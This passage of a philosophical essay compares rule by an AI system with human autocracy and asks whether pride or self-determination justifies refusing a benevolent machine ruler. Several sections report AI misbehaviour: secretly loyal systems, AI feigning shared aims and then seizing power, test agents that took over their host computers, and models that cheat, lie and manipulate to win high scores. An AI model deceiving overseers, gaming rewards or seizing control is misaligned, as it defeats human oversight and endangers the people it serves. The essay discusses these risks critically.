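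In *Into the darkness?*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) worries about this sort of ruler. He fears that even if humanity survives AI, the technology will bring "endless tyranny" by states and very rich men. To resist a government, people have to find one another, argue and make plans, and an AI system that read all their messages could send the police before they had finished. Bertram doubts that people could even shelter the regime's victims, as some did in Nazi Germany, because an extra family in the basement would change the readings on the household's smart devices, such as its heating controls. Such a regime would not need its subjects to spy for it, as La Boétie's tyrant did.

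Bertram mentions that ageing and death will still remove some individual rulers. He is thinking of the near future and describes his mood as deep pessimism, so the post is better read as a fear than a forecast. He would like to believe that people could still resist a tyranny, perhaps by using its own tools against it, but does not explain how.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, explains in more detail how one person or a small group might take power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to him and that pass this loyalty on to the systems they help design, some of which end up in the army's robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons or hack into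 other people's systems. In one of the report's scenarios, the army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first.

After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, since machines could do the strikers' jobs. La Boétie thought most tyrants were killed by their friends, but the new ruler could remove that danger by using machines in place of the friends who had helped him. The report suggests that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. If the autocrat in the first valley ordered his machines to close the road every winter after his death, his valley would gradually become very like the second.

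All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared, able to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. Forethought also thinks that precautions could make the risk very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, train it to obey the law, inspect it for hidden loyalties, and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. In the example, these measures would stop any one person from filling 60 posts with machines that obey only him.

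An autocrat who dismissed his human guards would also come to depend on his machines. Unlike eighty officials, who each have their own conscience, eighty copies of one AI system may all behave in the same way, including when something goes wrong with them. The report warns that if the systems were only pretending to share the ruler's aims, his coup might succeed only until they took power for themselves. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In it, Paul Christiano, who ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, discusses an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computers running the test. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents did not treat human beings as obstacles and had no ambition to take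 over completely. If he is right, an autocrat who replaced his human guards to avoid a coup might still face one from the machines.

### Which takeover would be worse?

If a human and a machine could both rule without anyone's consent, people might still prefer one to the other. Tom Davidson, who worked on the report about coups, compares them in a short research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but he calls the note rough and says he is not very confident in it.

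Davidson's main reason is that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He attributes this to their training, since developers can watch a model closely and reward it for behaving well, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. He acknowledges that AI must also be compared with the kind of people who seize power, who are more likely than the average person to be narcissistic, ruthless and manipulative. A human ruler may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He adds that a superintelligent ruler would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who took advice from AI might avoid them too.

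Davidson himself gives most of the reasons on the other side. If an AI has seized power, its training has gone badly wrong. Its developers might have given it good values and failed only to make it accept human control, but they might have failed at both. Nearly everyone, including most tyrants, likes friendship, games and pleasure, whereas a future AI could value almost anything. Future models may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity and not kindness, and a ruler with such drives might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth nothing to anyone. A human tyrant with no rivals left would also have less reason to be cruel. In a discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had considered the question earlier and decided that human takeover was probably better.

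Davidson's argument about training has weakened since he wrote. Christiano says, in the lectures he presents with Wiblin, that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalised the cheating, the models sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly. Their good behaviour is therefore less reliable evidence of how they would act in power, though this does not make them worse than a human tyrant.

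Davidson's uncertainty about what an AI would value also matters more if the takeover is permanent. People who can remove a ruler might reasonably take a chance on one whose character they do not know, since a bad choice may mean ten unhappy years. If they can never remove the ruler, they should care much less about how it would behave on average and much more about the worst it might do. This counts against a permanent machine ruler whose values nobody understands, and nearly as much against a permanent human ruler, because the person most likely to become one is not chosen at random.

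Davidson compares how well each ruler would treat people, but someone who objects to unchecked power itself will say that both takeovers leave people with a master.

### A longer wrong or a different one?

Pettit's definition of domination does not mention time. If a woman spends her whole life in the second valley, her days are the same whether the machine's rule ends just after she dies or lasts another thousand years. On this view, permanence adds victims but does not create a new kind of wrong. If a town of 5,000 people replaces its population every eighty years, a machine that rules it for eight centuries dominates 50,000 people, ten times as many as one that rules for eighty years.

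Once nobody can end a machine's rule, people lose a check on their ruler. Sparrow holds that citizens must be able to overthrow their government in the last resort. Even a very secure human autocrat has to wonder how many of his officials would obey a monstrous order, and this probably makes him behave a little better. But this check is crude, because it belongs mainly to the autocrat's guards and may do nothing about ordinary injustices such as a closed road. Roman slaves could in principle have risen together against their masters, and no republican thinks that this made them free. Losing the power to revolt therefore makes people's subjection more complete, but they were already subject to someone when they had it.

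Permanence does change what people can blame themselves for. La Boétie called the subjects of tyrants accomplices in their own oppression because he believed that they could end it whenever they chose. That charge makes no sense after the sixtieth machine. People who obey when no refusal could succeed are not servile, and their servitude is no longer voluntary. They also lose a chance that the subjects of even the worst human tyrants have had, to help free their grandchildren. A woman who hides a forbidden book or teaches her son to think for himself may be contributing to a revolution that she will never see, but not if nobody can ever remove the ruler.

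The case for a separate wrong is clearest when someone makes a rule permanent. That person deprives everyone born afterwards of a power that subjects had always had, without being able to ask them. The builders of the AI in the second valley did this if they made the machine impossible to remove. An autocrat who installs his sixtieth machine does it too, even if he treats people exactly as he did the day before.

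Permanence therefore does not separate machine rulers from human ones as clearly as a human tyrant's mortality suggests. A human ruler with enough machines can make his rule almost permanent, and a machine's rule need not be permanent. Builders who still controlled their system could limit its rule to twenty years and require the town to keep enough people who knew how to run the turbine and clear the road. If the machine did stop at the end of its term, the townspeople would find it easier to get rid of than a king whose sons could succeed him.

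## Is human pride a good reason to refuse a superior machine?

Suppose the builders of the AI in the second valley had limited its rule to twenty years and asked the townspeople to vote on it first. One woman votes no. She accepts that the machine would govern well and that its rule would end, but she says she is too proud to live under it. Her neighbours think pride is a silly reason to turn down a warm house.

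Whether they are right depends on what hurts her pride. She may hate the thought that something is cleverer than human beings. She may not mind that, but object to taking orders from it. Or she might put up with its orders if she had no choice, as a prisoner does, but refuse to agree to them.

### Being surpassed

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, talked about this kind of pride on the BBC in 1951. He said that if a machine could think better than people, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", even if people kept control of the machines, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He added that pigs or rats could in theory humble people in the same way, but nobody worries about this because their intelligence has increased so little. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* suggests that Turing almost welcomed the lesson in humility.

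Science had hurt human pride before. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, first published in German in 1917, Freud (1920) counted three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from animals. Freud thought his own work had dealt the third and most painful blow, by showing that the ego "is not master in its own house".

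People had taken the earth's central position as a sign that they were lords of the world, but losing it did not mean they had to obey anybody new, and neither did Darwin's discovery. Freud's own blow comes closest to a loss of control, but he says that nothing foreign has entered the ego, because the impulses it cannot command belong to the same person. The people of the second valley could not say this about their machine. Freud also thought that pride in being unlike the animals comes late. Children are not surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, and some peoples have happily traced their descent from an animal. This suggests that people learn this sort of pride, so they can probably also learn to do without it.

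The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski has added AI to Freud's list in his book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Blow"). According to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, he argues that machines will outdo people in many and perhaps all intellectual fields, and that this is especially humiliating because people made the machines. By late 2026, AI systems did better than nearly everyone on many well-defined problems in mathematics and programming, but not at everything people need intelligence for.

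Safranski consoles his readers by saying that people were wrong to think intelligence made them special. He thinks spirit does, because people suffer, hope and fear, while a machine has no inner life. Turing observed that speakers on this subject usually offered such a "grain of comfort", some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and he declined to offer one. The columnist in Mint objects that nobody knows whether AI will always lack consciousness. Even if it does, people who base their pride on what machines cannot do may have to keep finding new grounds for it. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes experiments in which people wrote imaginary job applications. Those who had just read about automation stressed their creative skills more than those who had read about competition from foreign workers. Xu and colleagues (2025)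 set out to test whether people see the ability to think and act as a less important part of being human when they see robots display it.

The philosopher Günther Anders thought machines could also make people ashamed. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), a book about human obsolescence, he recalls visiting an exhibition of technology in California in 1942 with an acquaintance he calls T. As the machines ran, T. fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders called this "Promethean shame". He thought T. was ashamed of having been born rather than carefully designed like the machines. T. was judging his hands by a standard that suits machines, so they could only do badly. Such shame may do more damage than wounded pride, because someone ashamed of his own judgement may be glad to let a machine decide for him.

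Chess players have had longer than most people to get used to being surpassed by machines. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. People still play chess and follow the human championship. Players use programs to prepare for games, and spectators use them to spot mistakes that the champion has missed. A player who gets tired of a program's advice can stop using it.

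Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best Go players of his time, took losing to a machine harder. He lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. It would be unfair to call his reaction vanity, because someone who has worked since childhood to be the best loses a real goal when a machine puts it out of reach. An amateur who plays to beat her brother has no such goal to lose. But AlphaGo had no power over Lee, even though it ended his ambition, so his experience is of little help in deciding whether to refuse a machine as a ruler.

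### Losing a job to a robot

Many people may lose their jobs to machines. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, examined how people feel about this in eleven scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 participants in Europe and North America. In the typical experiment, participants read about a firm that was going to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge this as outsiders and others to imagine that their own job was at stake (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019).

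*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 per cent of the outsiders preferred human replacements, compared with 40 per cent of those who imagined losing their own job. Participants expected a robot to do more harm to their economic future than a human replacement would, but less to their self-worth, apparently because people compare themselves less with machines than with other people. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that the effect also appeared among people who had actually become unemployed recently. Big Think describes a separate survey of 296 manufacturing workers, in which a third expected technology to replace them soon but still preferred this to losing their jobs to other people.

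These results suggest that pride is mainly about rivals. If people's pride suffered most when machines surpassed them, the results should have been the opposite. A worker replaced by a younger colleague wonders what the colleague has that he lacks, but he is less likely to wonder this about a robot arm. Perhaps the same is true of rulers, since a man in the first valley can ask why the autocrat, of all people, gets to close the road.

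The finding may not last. In 2019 few office workers had seen a machine that could write a decent report. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a paper about journalism and communication students, points out that comparing themselves with a superior performer can make people feel that their own competence is deficient, especially when the skill matters and the gap looks hard to close. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats the risk of losing one's occupation to AI as an important threat to identity. People who work beside an AI system all day may well come to see it as a rival.

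Other experiments suggest that machines hurt people in a different way. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* reports five of them, with 850 participants. Replacement by AI threatened people's sense of control, while replacement by a person threatened their sense of belonging. The researchers measured this partly through product choices. Of the participants replaced by AI, 41.8 per cent chose products with large logos, which they might use to signal status, compared with 23.9 per cent of those replaced by a person. The difference largely disappeared when participants first wrote about what they valued, such as their families. Choosing a large logo is a rather indirect sign of feeling powerless, but the result fits the idea that people mind being unable to control a machine more than they mind its being better than they are.

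### Benevolent managers

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a case very like the second valley. In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than people have, and they have found that they need to run them because too much self-assertion by a species causes instability. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators, who welcome this, and resisters, who campaign under slogans such as "Defend humanity".

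Critics of what they call speciesism would say that the resisters are prejudiced, since favouring human beings for being human is like favouring white people for being white. Williams replies that the preference does not depend on believing that human beings matter to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anybody could be important or unimportant. Human beings are important *to us*, and we act on this all the time. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams concludes that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people already have. They rarely have to state it, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

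Williams also thinks that favoring humans differs from racism and sexism. When challenged, racists and sexists had to produce further reasons, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of women, and these reasons were false. "It's a human being" seems to be a reason by itself. Williams also says that the only question there could be about other animals is how we should treat them, whereas a man who thinks this is the only question about women is already prejudiced, because women can answer him. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, objects that Williams underestimates how similar these prejudices are and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu, and Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that readers have misunderstood Williams's essay.

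Williams's point about answering back supports preferring human beings to pigs, but may not support preferring them to machines. An AI system that could ask for reasons and argue about them would be in the same position as the women in his example. Williams recognizes this about the aliens, saying that anyone who thought only about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. Loyalty to humanity might therefore justify refusing to be ruled by such a machine, but it would not justify ignoring any claims the machine itself had.

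Williams argues against the collaborators by considering where their principles could lead. If they welcome the aliens because of moral principles that any rational being could share, the aliens might conclude from those same principles that human beings are beyond reform and that this part of the universe would be better without them. The collaborators might be reluctant to agree, but they could not be sure that their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question that then seems to be left is "Which side are you on?"

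This is a good reply to anyone who would let an outside judge decide whether humanity deserves to exist, but it has less force against a friendly machine that wants to close a road. Williams's aliens also intend to change people's culture, whereas a machine that left the town's songs and quarrels alone would give resisters less to defend. Loyalty to a side can also be a poor basis for choosing a ruler. Williams admits that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. In the valleys, loyalty to the species would favour the human autocrat over the machine even if both treated people identically, and a much crueller autocrat could use the slogan "Defend humanity" to stop people asking a machine for help.

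### Stealing the leading role

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has a complaint about machines that would apply even if they never interfered with anyone. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is about the Culture, the society in a series of science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy, beautiful and rich, and usually live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds "usurp the role of main character". He compares them with the lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four human children merely accompany him, and he finds the same flaw in Christianity. He asks readers whether they would prefer a world with all the Culture's wealth, health and freedom but no Minds.

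Yudkowsky expects some readers to object that only a small, mean soul cannot bear anyone being better than it. He answers that he already believes the universe contains vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his own, and that he would like human beings to grow gradually into such minds. But he does not want people to share a playing field with superintelligences that have no need of them. The people in Banks's fiction try to feel useful by helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do this better and faster, so Yudkowsky doubts that this work can give their lives a point.

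This answers the charge of envy quite well, since an envious person would also mind superior beings a billion light years away. The argument about main characters is less convincing, because most people have never been one. A woman who bakes bread in a town of 5,000 does not steer history and may not wish to. Yudkowsky could say that she belongs to a species that chooses its own future, but her share in that choice is already tiny. Whether her life would be worse if she had less to decide is a different question from whether her pride should suffer. One commenter on the essay adds that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will do so first and overshadow the others. Another thinks the people of the Culture do need the Minds, to protect them from humans who want power and glory.

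Yudkowsky would rather begin with a superintelligence that has no experiences, partly because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient being. Such a machine would arguably not be a character, so it could hardly take the leading role from human beings. But if it made every important decision, human beings would have little say in what happened, like the children in Narnia. So his objection seems to be partly about who decides, not only about who comes first.

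### Saying yes

A person can be less clever than a machine, and even live under its rule, without having done anything shameful. But if she votes for its rule, she is responsible for her vote. Kant discusses this kind of responsibility in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he says that people owe it to themselves not to be servile. Someone who makes himself a worm, he writes, cannot complain afterwards if people step on him. Taken literally, this is too harsh, because on Kant's own theory the man keeps his dignity, though groveling does make it harder for him to object.

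In the same discussion Kant says that nobody has a duty to be humble when comparing themselves with other finite beings, even a seraph, an angel of the highest rank. He also condemns people who try to increase their worth by outdoing others. For Kant, then, a person has no less dignity than a being far above her in ability, and she would not gain dignity by overtaking it.

The American philosopher Thomas Hill explains what is wrong with servility in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). One example is the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to another city whenever his career requires it. She is happy, and nobody forces her. Hill thinks she is servile because she does not understand that her moral rights are equal to her husband's, or does not take them seriously enough. He does not object to devotion itself. If she fully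 understood her rights and still chose to give way about the guests, she need not be servile. A man who bows and scrapes to keep his job, because his children would otherwise go hungry, may also know what he is entitled to.

Hill does not think the wife's consent removes every objection. Someone who believes she has no right to refuse does not give up that right by agreeing. He also suggests that people cannot waive a certain minimum of respect.

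On Hill's account, whether a vote for the machine in the second valley is servile depends on the voter's reasons. A farmer votes for it because he thinks the town will starve without it. A nurse votes for it because it predicts avalanches better than the council does, and she would vote it out if it did badly and the town had another chance. A teacher votes for it because he thinks its far greater intelligence gives it the right to decide for him. Only the teacher is servile, because he confuses being better at deciding with being entitled to decide. The machine may predict exactly how dangerous the pass is in January, but this does not settle who should choose whether a grown woman takes the risk.

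Sparrow accepts reasons like the farmer's when he allows that people should sometimes agree to become an AI's pets. The farmer can vote yes and still regret that he will have a master. None of these three voters can consent for the woman who voted no, though she will have to live with the result.

Feeling surpassed might also make people more willing to accept the machine for the wrong reason. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* links the threat of robots to a preference for social hierarchy. In the first of three experiments, 270 Chinese participants read either that robots might take over human jobs or that robots were just a fad. The researchers expected the first article to lower people's sense of control and make hierarchy more attractive to them. The effect was weaker when people thought society could manage robots well. Liking hierarchy is not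 the same as being servile, but it would still be a bad idea to hold this vote in a town that had lost confidence in itself.

### Vanity, prejudice and self-respect

The woman's neighbours would be right to suspect the motives of some people who agree with her. In another lecture from around 1951, Turing predicted that intellectuals would oppose intelligent machines for fear of losing their jobs. A professor who says machine rule would insult the human race may mostly be upset that people will stop asking professors for advice.

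The woman can reply that her own pride is self-respect, because she wants only the equal standing with the machine that she already has with a cleverer neighbour.

Her neighbours might answer that this sort of equality is convenient for human beings, who demand it from those above them but do not offer it to pigs. Williams discusses a similar argument by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. If people may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then visitors from space as far above us as we are above animals could claim the right to eat us. Williams points out that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal can understand, rather than the size of the gap. The woman can similarly reply that anyone who can ask for a reason and understand the answer has full standing, and that extra intelligence does not add to it. This principle would also protect aliens, and perhaps some machines,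 so it would not be a species prejudice. But newborn babies and many people with severe dementia cannot ask for reasons. To protect them, she would need another principle, or some of the loyalty to human beings that Williams defends.

She can test her motives by imagining that the candidate is instead the autocrat from the first valley, offering the same warm houses, closed road and dark evenings for twenty years. If she would vote for him, she objects only to having a machine as her master, which might be loyalty to her species or the vanity her neighbours suspect. If she would refuse him too, she has a good reason to refuse the machine, but it applies equally to a man. Like the participants who would rather lose their jobs to a robot, she might even find the man harder to bear, because she could hardly help comparing herself with him.

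## Is a human life worth less without self-determination?

The woman who votes against the machine may think that her life, and her children's lives, would be worth less if someone else had the final say over them. This reason has little to do with pride. "Worth less" could mean that people without self-determination matter less morally, that their lives go less well for them, or that their lives have less meaning. The first claim is false, but the other two may be true, and the three are easy to confuse.

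### Moral worth

People's moral worth doesn't depend on their freedom. If it did, a slaveholder would lower a woman's worth by enslaving her, and beating her would be less wrong than beating her free sister. Nobody who opposes slavery believes this, and it contradicts Kant's idea of dignity, which enslaved people keep however their owners treat them. Babies have never directed their own lives, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will, but hurting them is no less serious.

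The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan would dispute what I have just said about babies and disabled people, because they think moral status depends largely on mental capacities. But their view doesn't support the claim that a life is worth less without self-determination either. A healthy adult who comes under a ruler's control can reason and plan as well as before, so she matters just as much by their standard.

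The distinction between worth and freedom applies to machines too. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that people ought not, other things being equal, to create AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve. Bales objects that such servants would lack autonomy, an objection that would have little force unless they already mattered morally.

### Mill on choosing a plan of life

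John Stuart Mill sometimes sounds as if he thinks a human life is worth less without self-determination. In *On Liberty* (1859), he grants that a man who let others choose his plan of life might still follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks what "his comparative worth as a human being" would be. Mill probably means how far the man has developed his abilities, as one might compare two musicians, and not how much it would matter if someone mistreated him.

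Mill thinks that choosing exercises abilities that obeying does not. Someone who plans her own life has to observe, reason, decide and then keep to her decision, while someone who follows other people's plans needs only to imitate. He also argues that individuals know their own circumstances best, and that a way of living, like a pair of shoes, has to fit the individual. This second argument is weak against a superintelligence, which might know a person's circumstances and what suits her better than she does. But Mill adds that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself, and a machine could not provide that advantage by being more intelligent.

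On this account, the woman in the second valley seems to lose little. The AI decides when the road is open, where people may build and when the lights go off, but she still chooses her work, her friends and what to teach her children. Nearly every day, she uses the abilities Mill cares about. The people of the third valley, where nobody rules, also cannot cross the pass in winter, and it would be odd to say that snow has stunted them. Mill would have a much stronger complaint against a ruler that planned her career.

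A person without self-determination loses her part in public affairs. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagines a perfectly good despot with "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive people. He expects them to stop thinking about public questions, since nothing they think will make any difference. His argument applies equally well to a machine ruler.

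### Raz on being the author of a life

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation.

Raz uses two examples to explain what makes a range of options adequate. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to live, but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive. Both choose all day long, but neither can make much of a life from choices that are all trivial or all desperate.

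The townspeople have the same options in all three valleys, and much better ones than they would have in a pit, but their independence differs. In a passage that Bales quotes, Raz writes that coercion and manipulation "subject the will of one person to that of another". The autocrat can do this, and so can the AI if it has a will, but snow cannot. Raz's view therefore gives the townspeople much the same complaint against such an AI as against the autocrat.

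Two features of Raz's theory also weaken the complaint. He thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, which gives some support to Luck's idea of optimal freedom. He also does not think that every good life has to be autonomous. In a modern society, where people expect to choose their jobs and partners, someone who can't choose has little chance of living well. But Raz accepts that people have lived worthwhile lives in societies where parents arranged marriages and sons took over their fathers' trades. A woman born in the tenth generation of the AI's rule might live in a society like that, and on Raz's account she would then have lost less than her ancestors who had run the town themselves.

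### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. A woman floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her experiences for the next two. Nozick expects people to refuse to plug in. He concludes that they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the right experiences.

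People may also refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in such a machine and could leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to stay. This makes the thought experiment less decisive, though a majority still chose to leave a pleasant illusion for a reality they knew nothing about.

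The second valley's houses, avalanches and children are real, so it is not an experience machine. It is closer to Nozick's less famous "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever result a person would have produced, so she would not need to do anything. It disturbs Nozick most that all these machines would live people's lives for them. An AI that prevented every flood before the townspeople could organise their own defences would do part of this, even though the houses it kept dry would be real.

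### Meaning

A pleasant life can still seem pointless. *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* (2023) treats meaningfulness as a separate category of value and draws on philosophers such as Susan Wolf. Roughly, Wolf thinks a life has meaning when someone actively engages in things that they love and that are worth loving.

People can meet this condition without being free. Before he escaped from slavery in Maryland, Frederick Douglass secretly taught more than forty other enslaved people to read, and he later wrote that no work had ever been sweeter to him. He had almost no control over his own life, yet the teaching clearly had meaning. Some of that meaning came from defying the slaveholders, so his example doesn't defend masters, but it does count against the claim that life under a master must be meaningless.

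In Life & Letters (2026), a University of Texas magazine, a philosophy professor writes that about once a week he has a fit of dread at the thought that everyone may soon lose their job. He asks whether automation will bring "an irreparable loss of value in human life". He also cites a reassuring suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have found a life without hunting meaningless.

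The professor is worried about machines that do people's work, whoever controls them. If the townspeople owned the machines and voted on everything the machines did, the town's baker could still find that nobody needed her bread. But an autocrat with no machines would need bakers. So this threat to meaning comes from no longer being needed, and obedient machines could cause it as easily as a machine ruler could.

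### Pleasure and satisfied desires

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. If either theory is right, self-determination is good for people only when they enjoy it, want it or gain something else from it.

Both theories deserve more sympathy than Nozick's readers usually give them. Suppose that in a country with 100,000 births a year, 12 babies per thousand die under human government and only 2 would under the machine. Someone who prefers human government would have to tell a thousand pairs of parents every year that self-determination was worth their baby's death. Mill and Raz can reply that pleasure and health count too, but then they have to say how many babies' lives self-determination is worth.

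Desire theorists can also explain many objections to a machine ruler. If people want to run their own affairs and the ruler stops them, one of their important desires goes unsatisfied. The theory has difficulty with a ruler that can change what people want.

Suppose a woman has ten wishes and six of them come true. A ruler who granted two more would bring her to eight out of ten. A ruler who talked her out of the four unsatisfied wishes would bring her to six out of six, without giving her anything. If the share of satisfied desires is what matters, the second ruler has done better. One could count satisfied desires instead, but then a ruler could create new desires and satisfy them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that brings no pleasure, along with a lifetime's supply. The addict wakes each morning with a very strong desire for another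 dose and satisfies it at once. Her life seems no better, even after thousands of these desires have been satisfied.

This problem is relevant to existing AI systems. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, writes that some training methods aim to satisfy human preferences. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the answers people prefer. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving AI systems acceptable values, warns that autonomous systems might also change people's values.

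Desire theorists usually reply that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would keep if she understood the relevant facts, including where the desires came from. This excludes the desire for the drug, since most addicts would rather not be addicted. But a ruler could shape its subjects so thoroughly that they would be grateful even after learning exactly how it had done so, and the reply would not exclude their desires.

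### People shaped to be content

Slaveholders used a cruder method, keeping slaves ignorant because kindness alone did not make them content. Douglass wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". He later observed that a slave with a bad master wishes for a good one and, once he has a good one, wishes to be his own master.

A superintelligence might not have to. It could bring up children who read widely and argued well but never wanted to find out what lay beyond the pass. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that people dealing with such systems could still feel in control while their real power to affect the world shrank. If the children grow up happy and get everything they want, what have they lost?

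Bales offers the most useful answer, although he writes about AI servants and applying his argument to human subjects extends it. He imagines servants about as intelligent as people, who enjoy their work and never have to do anything wrong. They could leave whenever they liked but never do, because they were created wanting to serve. Bales thinks this impairs their autonomy in two ways. First, all their desires derive from someone else's. They want to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean floor. Second, they have these desires only because the desires suit their makers.

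The point about derived desires mostly doesn't apply when the roles are reversed. The contented townspeople want to bake, sing and raise families, and these desires don't derive from the ruler's. The townspeople are more like the labradors that Bales discusses. People bred labradors to enjoy retrieving, but the dogs have many other desires, and he doesn't think breeding them impairs their autonomy as creating willing servants would. He adds that respecting a dog's agency probably takes less than respecting a person's. A ruler that bred human beings as people breed labradors would therefore still do them a serious wrong.

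His point about where the desires come from applies much better to human beings. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less diligent but thriving in her own way, until a dean hypnotises her to make her psychologically like Ann. The two women now want the same things, but Beth's desires do not seem to be her own. Bales's explanation is that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it disrespects her as an agent. Adults the ruler reshaped would be in Beth's position, and children it raised never to want power would be in a similar one.

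The argument is stronger for human subjects than for AI servants in two respects. Bales has to answer the objection that a willing servant has no complaint, because it would never have existed if it hadn't been made willing. He uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. But a girl in the valley would have existed anyway and could have grown up with other wishes, so the objection doesn't arise unless the ruler also decides who is born. Bales also worries that he may be wrongly applying human ideas of autonomy to machines, which isn't a concern when the subjects are human.

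The ruler could say that it shapes children for their own good, as parents do. Bales suspects that autonomy can survive such shaping if a creator chooses someone's goals with her flourishing in mind and leaves her considerable freedom to decide how to pursue it. Good parents accept that their children may reject what they were taught. The ruler would have to accept that some children might grow up wanting to open the road or get rid of the ruler. If it made sure they never thought of doing either, it would fail this test, however sincerely it cared about their happiness.

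A human ruler can fail the test too. Bales begins with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which human officials give babies electric shocks so that they will grow up disliking flowers and keep working in factories. C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that any generation able to shape its descendants as it liked would have power over all of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the similar complaint that AI safety work seeks too much control over the values that will guide the future. A machine could probably shape people more precisely than Huxley's officials, but it would be doing the same kind of thing.

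### Choosing one's own values

Children who could never reject the ruler would lack the ability to change what they most deeply value, which the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen consider central to human intelligence. In *Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment*, they call decisions that bring about such a change "existential choices". For example, a monk who leaves his order to marry may come to care most about things he used to regard as distractions.

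Tubert and Tiehen use this idea to argue that nobody can guarantee the values of an AI system with human-like general intelligence. They say that anyone who creates such a system also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. They discuss the argument with Blackman in *Existentialist Risk*, an episode of his podcast.

The argument depends on what general intelligence includes. If it includes everything human minds can do, the conclusion follows fairly directly. But a machine might understand many values without being able to adopt any of them, just as a historian can understand feudal honour without wanting to fight a duel. Builders might be satisfied with a machine that could do everything except change its deepest values.

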